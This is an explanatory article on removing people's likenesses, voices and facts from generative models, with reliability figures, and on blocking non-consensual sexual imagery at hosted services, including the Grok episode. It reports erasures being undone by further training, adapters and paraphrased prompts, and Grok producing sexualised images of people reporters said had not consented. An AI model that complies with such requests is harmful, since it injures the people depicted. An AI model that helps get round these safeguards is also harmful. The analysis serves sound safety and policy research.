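Models often represent related people in similar ways. Removing one technology executive from a model may therefore damage its pictures of another, even if the two don't look much alike. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) presents CFS, a method designed to limit this damage. CFS corrects the internal numbers the model computes while processing a prompt and leaves its weights unchanged.

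CFS relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given word. The researchers trained one on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 4,000 prompts that named 100 celebrities. For each target they compared the features in prompts that named the person with the features in all the others. The difference between the two averages gives a direction d, scaled to length 1, which represents the target. When a user enters a prompt, the software measures how far each word's features z point in that direction:

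m = max((z − μ) · d, 0)

where μ is the average over prompts that don't name the target. It then subtracts that amount, multiplied by a strength s between 0 and 1:

z_new = z − s m d

If a word scores 3, full strength lowers the score to 0 and half strength lowers it to 1.5. A word that scores −1 stays as it is. Methods that subtract a fixed amount from every word are cruder because they also alter prompts that have little to do with the target.

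The researchers tested eight targets and chose four related people for each, such as Joe Biden for Barack Obama and Natalie Portman for Scarlett Johansson. Faces generated with steering had an average similarity to those generated from the same prompts without it of 0.16 for the targets and 0.76 for the related people. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 15.7 to 16.1. The method also responds to some descriptions that avoid the name. For example, "CEO of Tesla" produced a signal 63% as strong as "Elon Musk" did.

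The 0.16 needs some caution because the comparison used pictures from the unmodified model instead of real photos, and that model did not draw every celebrity consistently. Across different prompts for the same person, its pictures had similarities between about 0.15 and 0.66. In 21% of the steered pictures of targets, the software found no face to compare. The directions for Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo also overlapped, so removing one could still affect the other.

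Adding a person takes less than a megabyte of stored data and no retraining. But CFS works only while the operator runs the model, because someone with a copy of the weights and code can switch the correction off.

### Voices

Modern text-to-speech systems can imitate a person from a three-second recording, even if that person's voice was never in the training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tested whether removing a speaker's recordings from the training data reduces a model's ability to imitate that speaker. They trained VoiceBox, a speech model, on a large collection of English recordings, then retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers. When they gave each model a clip of one of those speakers, the similarity between the clip and the imitation was 0.71 for the original model and 0.69 for the retrained one. Retraining is the most thorough and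 expensive way to delete someone's data, but it hardly reduced the model's ability to imitate the removed speakers.

Teacher-Guided Unlearning trains the speech model VoiceBox to answer recordings of a particular person in a random voice instead of that person's own. VoiceBox already speaks in a random voice when it is given only text. For each of the person's recordings, the original model therefore reads the transcript in a random voice, and the new model learns to produce that speech when it is given the recording. Training continues as usual for everyone else. Changing the pitch of the person's voice would be simpler, but a user could change it back.

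The method reduced the similarity for the ten speakers from 0.71 to 0.17, which is about the similarity between two different people. For other speakers it fell from 0.65 to 0.63, and the share of words that came out wrong rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. The method also worked for one speaker who was not in the training data.

*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) rebuilt the method on another speech model, F5-TTS, with weaker results. Similarity for ten speakers fell only from 0.66 to 0.51, and the damage to other voices was greater. Training took 430 hours on two graphics cards. The paper's alternative, TruS, needs one recording of the person and no training. It steers the model while it speaks, roughly as CFS steers an image model. For ten speakers the model had never heard, TruS lowered similarity from 0.67 to 0.49, a useful reduction that still leaves a good deal of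 the voice.

### Facts about a person

A language model can reproduce a person's address or medical history. Training normally raises the probability p that the model assigns to a correct answer by reducing −log p. The simplest way to unlearn a fact is to do the reverse and increase −log p for the answers the model should forget. But −log p has no upper limit, so this training can keep damaging the model long after the fact is gone. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they tried reversed training on VoiceBox, a speech model. It became worse at imitating everyone's voice and made more than twice as many word errors.

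TOFU, a well-known benchmark that Pratyush Maini and colleagues published in 2024, tests the unlearning of personal facts. The researchers invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each one, on subjects such as birthplace and books. After fine-tuning language models on all 200, they tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could also train a comparison model on data that certainly contained nothing about the forgotten ones. A successfully unlearned model should answer questions about those authors much as the comparison model does, and still answer correctly about the rest. The researchers concluded that none of the methods they tested, including reversed training, unlearned effectively.

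### One request from start to finish

Suppose Mara Lindqvist, a fictional stage actor, asks a company to remove her from its image service. The company offers a generator that takes written prompts and a portrait tool that takes photos.

She has to prove her identity, because otherwise anyone could have a rival or a politician removed. She supplies her legal name, stage name and common misspellings for the generator, and photographs for the portrait tool. IREU can work with one photograph, but she sends 15 so the company can train on some and keep the rest for testing.

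The company first checks whether the generator can produce her likeness from her name. It runs 64 prompts containing her name, and a face recogniser identifies her in 38 of the pictures. If it had identified her in none, as with most private people, there would be nothing to unlearn from the generator, and the company would need to change only the portrait tool.

Engineers then make 64 pairs of training pictures, each with one picture of her face and one of an anonymous face, and fine-tune the generator as in CePU. For the portrait tool, they swap another face into her photos, work out which parts of the embedding depend on identity, and retrain the encoder as in IREU. The computation for the generator takes less than an hour, but choosing prompts and checking results take longer.

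For the final test, the company runs 64 new prompts and finds her in none of the pictures. That doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 4.6%, the chance of seeing no failures would still be

0.954⁶⁴ ≈ 0.05

or one in 20. At that rate, a user who requested 1,000 pictures would get about 46 of her. A company that wanted to rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would need about 3,000 pictures without a failure.

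The company also tests the recogniser on 256 pictures of four actors who resemble Lindqvist. It identified the right person in 160 of them before the change and in 140 after, a drop of one in eight. Someone has to decide whether that drop is acceptable to the four actors, who did not ask for the change. In the portrait tool, engineers upload the photos of Lindqvist that they kept out of training, and software and human judges check that the results no longer look like her.

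The company can then put the new weights on its servers, and everyone using the model there gets the new version at once. If people can also download the model, copies they already have won't change, and further training may restore her face even in the new version. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most erasure methods were designed with limited attention to this risk. The company also has to keep her name and photos on file, because its next model may learn her face again and need the same unlearning.

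Lindqvist's request is manageable because she is one person. IREU's largest test removed five people from one encoder, Teacher-Guided Unlearning removed ten speakers, and UCE's picture quality collapsed when it removed between 100 and 500 artists. StopNCII's caseload, by comparison, is in the hundreds of thousands.

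## Whether unlearning holds

In Mara Lindqvist's case, the company tested its edited model once, with prompts it had written itself. That test could not show how the model would respond to prompts nobody had thought of, or how it would behave after further training. Researchers have studied both situations and found that many erased subjects reappear.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes some kind of output less likely, either by changing the model or by putting a filter around it. By these definitions, nearly every method of identity unlearning is suppression. The exception is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who retrained a speech model without ten speakers' data and found that it could still imitate them.

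The surest way to remove data is to train a new model without it. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but it guarantees only that the data had no influence on the new model's weights. In the Spiderman example, a model retrained without the copyrighted pictures may still learn the character from photos of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could delete those photos too, and then everything about comic books, spiders and red-and-blue clothing. That might prevent pictures of Spiderman, but it would also remove much that nobody objected to, and Bogen and colleagues see no obvious point at which to stop deleting.

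Something similar happened with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some of these were personal photos that showed Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a recognisable version of him.

Filtering nudity out of training data has also had limited success. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.1, whose training data the developer had filtered. In pictures generated from the same 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector found 751 exposed body parts for the older model and 515 for the newer one. These totals include feet and armpits, but detections of female breasts only halved, from 267 to 133. Some nudes may have slipped through the filter, so the newer model may not have composed all of this nudity from innocent pictures.

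Suppressing a model's output may leave the information in its weights, so it may not satisfy a law that requires a company to delete someone's data from the model. Users can also supply what a model lacks. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one man's data. A user types in public facts about him, and the model infers his state of health from what it learned about similar people. With images, an uploaded photo can likewise supply the missing information.

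This argument shows that unlearning can't be guaranteed to work, but not how often it fails. A method that failed once in 10,000 requests would still be useful. Bogen and colleagues themselves recommend that courts and regulators judge companies by reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

Some later work offers a limited guarantee about outputs. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain only the part of an image generator that encodes the prompt, so that prompts about the target look like neutral ones to the rest of the model. They prove that

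r ≤ r₀ + ½d

where r is the share of prompts about the target that still produce it, r₀ is the same share for neutral prompts, and ½d is the largest gap any classifier from a suitable set can find between the two kinds of encoded prompt. If the best classifier flagged 53% of the target prompts and 50% of the neutral ones, ½d would be 0.03. With r₀ at zero, the target could appear in at most 3% of pictures.

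Nobody can try every classifier, so an estimate of d may be too low. The bound is also an average over a chosen collection of prompts, and unlearning could fail far more often on an unusual description. The bound holds only if the encoder stays as the developer left it, and someone with a copy of the model could put the original encoder back.

### Prompts that avoid the name

Many methods train a model to respond differently to a word, so a description that avoids the word may still produce the removed content. *Semantic Surgery* tested this by erasing ten kinds of object, one at a time. It first used plain prompts, such as "A photo of" followed by the object, and then paraphrases, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an aeroplane. The table shows how often the erased object still appeared.

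| Method | Plain prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99% | 87% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 22% | 63% |
| Ablating Concepts | 3% | 48% |
| UCE | 2% | 28% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 14% |
| The paper's own method | 1.5% | 2% |

A developer who tested only the plain prompts would have thought that Ablating Concepts and UCE worked about equally well, and that both had removed the concept almost completely. The paper's own method measures how strongly each encoded prompt expresses the erased concept and subtracts that part before image generation starts, without changing the model's weights.

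The same weakness probably affects famous people most, since users can describe them by their jobs, films or spouses. A model usually stores no such facts about a private person.

Even prompts that name the person can vary enough to change the test result. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) removed ten celebrities together and tested the result on 2,000 pictures generated from prompts at eight levels of complexity. The celebrities remained recognisable after ESD and two other methods, but became unrecognisable when those methods used a wider variety of training prompts. Patel and colleagues had found that ESD removed Angelina Jolie completely, but they erased one person at a time, from a different model. A score of 0% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used in the test.

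### What happens after further training

Relearning is the return of an unlearned subject when someone trains the model further. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Naveen George and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on arbitrary subjects revived erased content with every unlearning method they examined. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues that this happens because erasure usually suppresses a concept without eliminating it, so later training can quickly reactivate it. Bogen and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, in which training on harmless, unrelated material brought back knowledge of biological hazards.

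*Erased but Recoverable* measured the effect in November 2026. The researchers erased the concept of a gun from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited model on four pictures of a dog. They ran a basic test before and after, as well as a harder one in which software searches for prompts that bring the gun back. These were the failure rates:

| Method | Basic test, before | Basic test, after | Prompt search, before | Prompt search, after |
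|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| SHACE, without its protective step | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Adding a LoRA adapter for the dog instead had a similar effect. With the adapter, ESD's failure rate was 6% on the basic test and 60% with the prompt search.

Good results before fine-tuning did not predict good results afterwards. SHACE, the paper's own method, did best before fine-tuning without its protective step, but after fine-tuning that version had the highest failure rate of the five on the basic test. The protective step keeps 30 attention heads, which are small parts of the attention layers, unchanged during erasure. After fine-tuning, these heads tend to work as they did in the original model, so an erasure that depends on altering them is more likely to be undone.

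The exact rates may not be reliable. Most are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so a change of two or four points could be chance. On a third test, which uses another way of searching for prompts, ESD's rate moved in the opposite direction, from 47% to 24%. The researchers tested nudity and Van Gogh's style but not faces, so an erased person's likeness may return at different rates.

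The dog experiment represents a user who has no interest in guns, whereas a harasser would train the model on images of the woman he wanted to see. The researchers acknowledge that no existing method of erasing content by editing weights, including theirs, offers a general guarantee against this kind of deliberate relearning.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested whether six edited models could relearn Van Gogh's style. The researchers trained new adapters for the models and kept the models' own weights frozen. With the adapters, four models produced the style in 81.5% to 98.5% of pictures, and the most resistant produced it in 27.5%. The model edited with the paper's own method had initially kept the style out of 99% of pictures, but produced it in every picture with the adapter. The researchers suggest that this reversibility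 could be useful if the requirement to erase something changes.

It is hard to tell how much of the old knowledge survived in those models, because an adapter can also add knowledge that a model never had. The dog experiment is better evidence of survival, because none of its training pictures showed a gun. Whether the knowledge survived or was added later hardly matters to the person in the pictures.

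### Uploads, adapters and older copies

Identity unlearning can act on a likeness that comes from the model's own weights, whether the model memorised a photograph or composes the person from things it learned separately. Unlearning is easier to check when the photograph was memorised, because an auditor can compare the output with the original. When the likeness is composed, someone has to decide whether a generated face looks too much like the person.

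Unlearning is much less effective when the user supplies a photo. Grok did not need any learned information about Nisha to alter her profile picture. The exceptions are portrait tools that work from an embedding. Their developers can retrain the encoder that produces it, as Shi and colleagues did, or the layers that use it.

Cancino Estrada and colleagues took the second approach in PIU. They changed only 4.29% of the model's parameters and left the face recogniser as it was. They trained on random blends of the templates from the target's photos, so that the model would forget the whole range of templates around her face, not just those from the photos they had. This training makes it harder to get around the change with a new photo, but it protects her only in that tool.

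Unlearning protects a person even less when the model can be downloaded, because a user can add an adapter that generates her likeness, whether or not the base model ever could. An edit also doesn't change copies that people downloaded earlier.

### From one person to hundreds

Erasing several people from a model is harder than erasing one, because two edits may need to move the same weight in opposite directions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Forget Many, Forget Right* that these conflicts either leave some targets in the model or make it worse at everything else. Their method reduces the conflicts and can erase 50 concepts in 120 seconds, but they tested it on objects, styles and explicit content, not on people.

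Other unlearning methods reach their limits earlier. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 12 published methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, erasing more objects until forgetting weakened or the model got worse. Only two methods, one of them the group's own, were still usable with 20 objects erased, while ESD reached its limit at five.

The largest comparison involving people used 200 celebrities, and *Semantic Surgery* reports the results. The researchers erased up to 100 and checked whether the model could still draw the other 100. They combined the two results into one score, the harmonic mean

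H = 2 / [1/(1 − e) + 1/s]

where e is the share of pictures in which a detector still recognised an erased celebrity, and s is the share in which it recognised a retained one. A perfect method would score 1. With 100 people erased, the scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 0.965 |
| MACE | 0.892 |
| UCE | 0.554 |
| Receler | 0.441 |

UCE's score of 0.554 is poor. If UCE had erased all 100 people completely, that score would mean the detector recognised the others in only about 38% of pictures. For the paper's own method, e was about 0.005 and s about 0.936. The length of the list has little effect on these results because the method alters a prompt only when it detects someone on the list.

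Measurements of how much erasing artists harms general picture quality differ widely. Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing 100 artists with UCE barely affected the FID, a measure of picture quality (lower is better). *Semantic Surgery* reports that the FID rose from 14.0 to 77.7 with the same number erased, using UCE figures from the MACE paper. One likely reason for the difference is the number of names each edit protected. The edit Gandikota and colleagues tested explicitly preserved about 900 other artists. If so, a developer would need to protect far more people than it erased and know in advance whom to protect.

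It is also hard to predict whose pictures will change when another person is removed. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) notes that identities share a common structure for faces, and measures how far pictures of other celebrities changed after Marilyn Monroe's removal. With an earlier method, Tom Cruise's pictures changed about twice as much as Melania Trump's, with FIDs of 9.33 and 4.46. A company using that method would have missed the larger change if it had checked only women who looked like Monroe. The paper's own method cut the figure for Cruise to 4.53 but barely affected the one for Trump.

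Real requests would also arrive over time. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) removed celebrities one after another and found a decline after just six. If each removal made everyone else 1% less recognisable, 100 removals would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original recognition rate. Real losses would be less regular. A company could avoid some of them by collecting requests and starting again from the original weights each time.

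For sexual images, a developer could make a model unlearn nudity instead of handling requests one by one, which would also protect people who never made a request. In *Semantic Surgery*'s test with 4,703 prompts, MACE reduced detections of exposed body parts from 751 to 123, and the paper's own method reduced them to one. But unlearning nudity would also affect art, medical pictures and consenting adult performers, and further training could reverse it in a downloaded model.

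### Giving up a face to be forgotten

To be removed from a model, a person may have to give its developer more data about herself, as Lindqvist did. A private person might do the same and then learn that the model never contained information about her.

Bogen and colleagues point out that suppression often requires a company to keep the information it wants to suppress. They compare this with an earlier scheme in which Facebook asked people to upload their intimate images so that it could find and remove copies. StopNCII later avoided that problem by computing hashes on the user's device.

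Identity unlearning could copy part of that design. Cancino Estrada and colleagues train from random noise and face templates rather than photos, so a company using PIU could ask people to compute templates on their own phones and send only those. People would not have to hand over photos of their homes or families. A leaked template would still be dangerous, because Arc2Face, the model used in the experiments, is designed to generate a person's face from exactly that kind of template.

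Publishing a model's edited weights may also reveal who asked for the edit. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng and colleagues identified erased objects and styles by comparing edited weights with the originals, and warned that a list of protected people could leak the same way.

### Who can check the result

The person who asked for unlearning may have no good way to confirm it. She could type her name into the service and look at the pictures, but if none resembled her, she would not know whether the company had changed the model or just blocked her name. Blocking her name may be enough for a hosted service, but it would not satisfy someone with a legal right to have her data removed from the model itself.

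An auditor with access to the weights could test the model without its filters, but would still have to rely on generated pictures, and on photos or a template of the person to compare them with, to tell whether she had been removed. The auditor could not look her up in the weights. Comparing the edited model with one retrained without her data wouldn't settle the question either, because two training runs on identical data can produce different models.

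Thorough testing takes many pictures. The 3,000 or so needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% cover only the kind of prompt that produced them. An auditor who wanted that assurance for ten kinds of prompt and 1,000 people would need

3,000 × 10 × 1,000 = 30,000,000 pictures

and would have to repeat the work whenever the company changed the model. An auditor could get by with far fewer by checking a random sample of people, though that would not tell any one of them whether her own request had worked.

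The auditor would also need an agreed standard. Shivam and colleagues know of no standard benchmark for removing one person while preserving related people. An auditor would have to decide, for example, whether a picture with no detectable face counts as successful unlearning. Such a picture protects the target, but it could mean the service has become worse for everyone who shares her name.

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but users can also reverse the unlearning. Hosting the model makes it harder for users to tamper with, though outsiders then depend on the operator for access to test it.

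### What unlearning adds to a hosted service

The case for identity unlearning is strongest when an operator keeps the weights on its own machines. Users then can't fine-tune the model unless the operator offers that option, and they can't attach their own adapters or go back to an older version. The operator can still undo the unlearning by accident, because routine updates train the model further. *Erased but Recoverable* recommends rechecking a model after each adaptation, which an operator can do before users see the new version.

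Unlearning can also protect against requests that a filter misses. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for pictures of someone who has asked not to appear. Of these, 9,000 use her name and 1,000 only describe her. A filter stops 99% of the requests that name her and none of the others. Without unlearning, the model produces her likeness in 60% of the named requests that get through and in half of the descriptions:

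9,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 554 pictures

Suppose unlearning lowers those rates to 0.5% and 10%:

9,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 + 1,000 × 0.1 ≈ 100 pictures

In this invented example, nearly all of the reduction is in requests that described her, which the filter could not recognise. If the unlearning, like the filter, had worked only on her name, it would have prevented about 54 pictures instead of 454. An operator that already blocks names therefore gains most from a method that works well on paraphrases, even if another method scores slightly better on prompts that include the name.

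## Blocking generation at a hosted service

An operator that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or withhold the finished image, regardless of what the model has learned or unlearned. Suppose a user uploads a clothed photo of a neighbour and asks a chatbot to show her in her underwear. The operator can intervene at five points.

### From request to delivery

Checking the prompt takes the least computation, because it happens before the image model starts. The check may use a list of banned words or a language model trained on examples of allowed and forbidden requests. A word list misses anything phrased differently. A language model catches more paraphrases, but the wording may not show whether a request is abusive. The same request for beachwear could come from a woman editing her own holiday photo or from someone harassing her.

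A check of the uploaded photo can establish that it shows a real person, that she looks under 18, or that it matches a known abuse image. But the neighbour's photo is harmless on its own, and "remove the clothes" is a different request if the upload shows a shop dummy, so the operator has to assess the photo and the prompt together.

Developers also train limits into the model. They reward a chatbot for declining forbidden requests instead of passing them to the image generator, and they may filter or unlearn nudity in the generator itself. A chatbot trained this way can base its refusal on the whole conversation, including a remark that the neighbour would hate the result. But training only makes a refusal more likely, and the chatbot may still comply if the request uses unfamiliar wording or a fictional setting.

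The operator can then check the generated image before delivering it. An output check works however the user phrased the request, and it catches nudity the user didn't ask for. Software can also compare the image with the uploaded photo to see whether the face is the same and the clothing has been removed. But a consensual image and an abusive one may look identical.

Finally, the operator can suspend the account. Account records may reveal patterns that checking each request separately would miss, such as one user uploading photos of twenty different women or repeatedly rewording a refused request. By then the user may already have some pictures, and can often open another account.

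### Small error rates at scale

Even a good filter lets many pictures through at a large service. Suppose users make 10 million requests a day, each for one image, and 1% of them are forbidden. If the filter misses 2% of those, then

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,000

forbidden images get through each day, or 730,000 a year. These numbers are invented. An output check that missed a tenth of what reached it would cut the daily figure to 200, provided the two checks failed on different requests. If the operator's rules didn't count a bikini edit as sexual, both checks would let it pass.

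Persistent users do better than the 2% suggests. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 35 times would succeed with probability

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

Suspending him after five refusals would lower that to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user learns from each refusal, but the calculation shows why filters and suspensions work better together.

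### Lists of people who have agreed

None of these checks can establish consent, so an operator has to get that information from the person shown. OpenAI built a system for this into Sora, a video app it launched in September 2025. A user who wanted to appear in videos made a short recording of her face and voice, which OpenAI also used to check her identity. She then chose who could use her likeness, and she could withdraw permission later. She could also see and delete videos that others made with it.

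Sora was meant to block depictions of living public figures who had not enrolled, but it sometimes failed. In the first weeks, users made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed, and OpenAI tightened its controls after he complained to his union. OpenAI had not extended the block to dead public figures, and in October 2025 it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and shut the app the following month.

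Whether a service allows or refuses edits of real people by default matters more than the list it keeps. If it allows edits of anyone who has not objected, a private person has to know about the service and enrol before someone targets her. She is protected without having to act if the service refuses edits of real people unless they have agreed. The software then only has to detect that an upload shows a real person and check whether she is on the list of people who have agreed, which is easier than recognising everyone who might object. This rule could have stopped the edits of Nisha's profile picture. It would also stop people from brightening a photo of their grandparents, unless the operator applied it only to changes of clothing, pose or setting.

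### The Grok episode

The most detailed evidence on a hosted service with weak controls concerns Grok. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), people could tag Grok's public account in a thread on X, use a chatbot built into X, or go to a separate app and website run by xAI, now SpaceXAI. Anyone could see the pictures the public account posted in open threads, but other pictures stayed private unless the user shared them.

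The public account had been able to edit photos since about April 2025. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The company says it learned of the sexual images on 28 December and began investigating. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

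In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the public account in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They reported their own estimate of the sexualised share alongside one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

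| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and journalists then checked a selection. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. As The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, it counted 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children. Each image in the sample stands for about 230 of the 4.6 million, so the 101 become

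101 × 230 ≈ 23,000

Chance alone could easily have made the count of 101 too high or too low by 20, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure depends heavily on the definition of a sexualized image and hardly at all on chance in the sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts. The total is therefore not a count of NCII, because it includes some invented people and perhaps some users who had edited photos of themselves. But it also leaves out everything people made in private.

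X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. That can explain only part of what happened, since Reuters had seen many users ask openly for bikinis. Understaffing may also have contributed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

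### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January 2026, X limited image generation by the public account to paying subscribers. In theory, their card details would make them easier to trace, but Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that users could give false information and pay with temporary cards. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues noted that this change did not apply to the separate app and website.

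These images did become less common in public. The Canadian commissioner cites counts by AI Forensics showing that the share of Grok's images with people in minimal clothing fell from over half in late December to close to 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall came before the second restriction could have had much effect, so it was probably due to the limit to subscribers or to fading interest.

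Grok still produced sexualised images when prompted in private. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not agreed. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and the reporters don't know whether xAI had changed anything in between.

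The reporters wrote their prompts to test Grok's limits, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly the same prompts, so operators could evidently block such requests with the technology available in January 2026, at least when users stated the lack of consent so plainly.

Other journalists found further gaps. On 26 January, CBS News could still use the app to put a reporter in a transparent bikini, and the tool also worked for verified X users in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how Grok readily undressed a male reporter for The Verge for free. In April, according to NewsX, NBC News found dozens of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok and posted on X within the past month. That is far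 fewer than millions, but it covers only what the reviewers could find in public.

### Pressure from governments

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and 35 US attorneys general demanded that xAI disable its ability to make such images, according to McCarter & English's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*. They also wanted X's users to be able to control whether Grok could alter their content. French police searched X's offices in Paris. A national block also cuts off every lawful use of the service, and Malaysia lifted its block within weeks.

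Formal investigations have moved more slowly than the product has changed. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened one on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots, and xAI had left its standalone app unrestricted. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not decided the case by early December. Very large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok.

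In June, Canada's privacy commissioner held X and xAI accountable for what users generate with Grok, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The companies had argued that users bear the main responsibility, and acknowledged having no process for getting consent from the people shown. By June they had several layers of safeguards, but had not shown that these worked. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok on X until they had comprehensive protection in place, but cannot compel this, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026).

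xAI says it has disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, where a state law against nudification tools took effect on 1 August 2026. The company is challenging the law in court. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok Imagine also received location controls, and that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota rose by more than 10%. The increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts xAI blocked before, and there seems to be no independent test from inside the state.

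xAI's rules already prohibited undressing real people everywhere. If it had something left to disable in Minnesota, the rule was presumably not stopping all such edits elsewhere. The location controls also depend on where the user is. A woman in Minneapolis gains no protection from them against a man in Wisconsin, or against a neighbour who disguises his location.

### Suspending and suing users

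In July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, alleging that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to make sexual images of adults and children. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI also wants him to cover its costs from lawsuits by his victims. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly generating explicit material.

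According to the complaint, which Techdirt quotes, xAI suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports of suspected child abuse material, leading to at least 244 arrests. Unlike a filter, an arrest can stop someone from using any tool. But Harwood allegedly uploaded photos through two accounts from 8 December to 18 February, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, which would mean he was still using Grok five weeks after X announced its ban.

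Reports also help only if they contain the right evidence. In the lawsuit over the images a man allegedly made of his stepdaughter, the plaintiffs say that xAI reported the case but attached only the original, innocent photo, and that it did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the internet address.

Suing users may discourage some of them, but few could pay a large judgment. Suing them also supports xAI's position that the person who typed the prompt is responsible. Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's article, generally favours holding users liable instead of platforms, but he found it strange for a company to sue someone for using its tool in a way the tool allowed.

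### Prevention compared with removal

In the invented example, the filter stops 98,000 of 100,000 forbidden images a day. A removal system that eventually deleted 98% of them would also leave 2,000, but people would have seen and saved many of the deleted images first, and the women in them would have had to find and report each one.

X was slow to remove some of the images Grok had generated. In CCDH's sample, 29% of the sexualised images of children were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. By 6 March, X had taken down 126 posts as NCII or child abuse material in response to reports from users in Canada. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate how much such material Grok's standalone service had generated.

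Harlan and colleagues want platforms to prevent NCII by design rather than treat it as an unavoidable part of online life. Removal is still necessary for images that a filter misses, images that already exist, and anything made with another tool.

### Lawful requests and other tools

Stricter filters refuse more lawful requests. If the filter in the example also rejects 1% of the 9.9 million permitted requests each day, it makes 99,000 wrong refusals, slightly more than its 98,000 correct ones. Those refused might include a surgeon illustrating a breast reconstruction, a painter who wants a nude figure to draw from, or a cartoonist putting a president in a bathtub. A small drop in the miss rate can burden many lawful users if it doubles the number of mistaken refusals.

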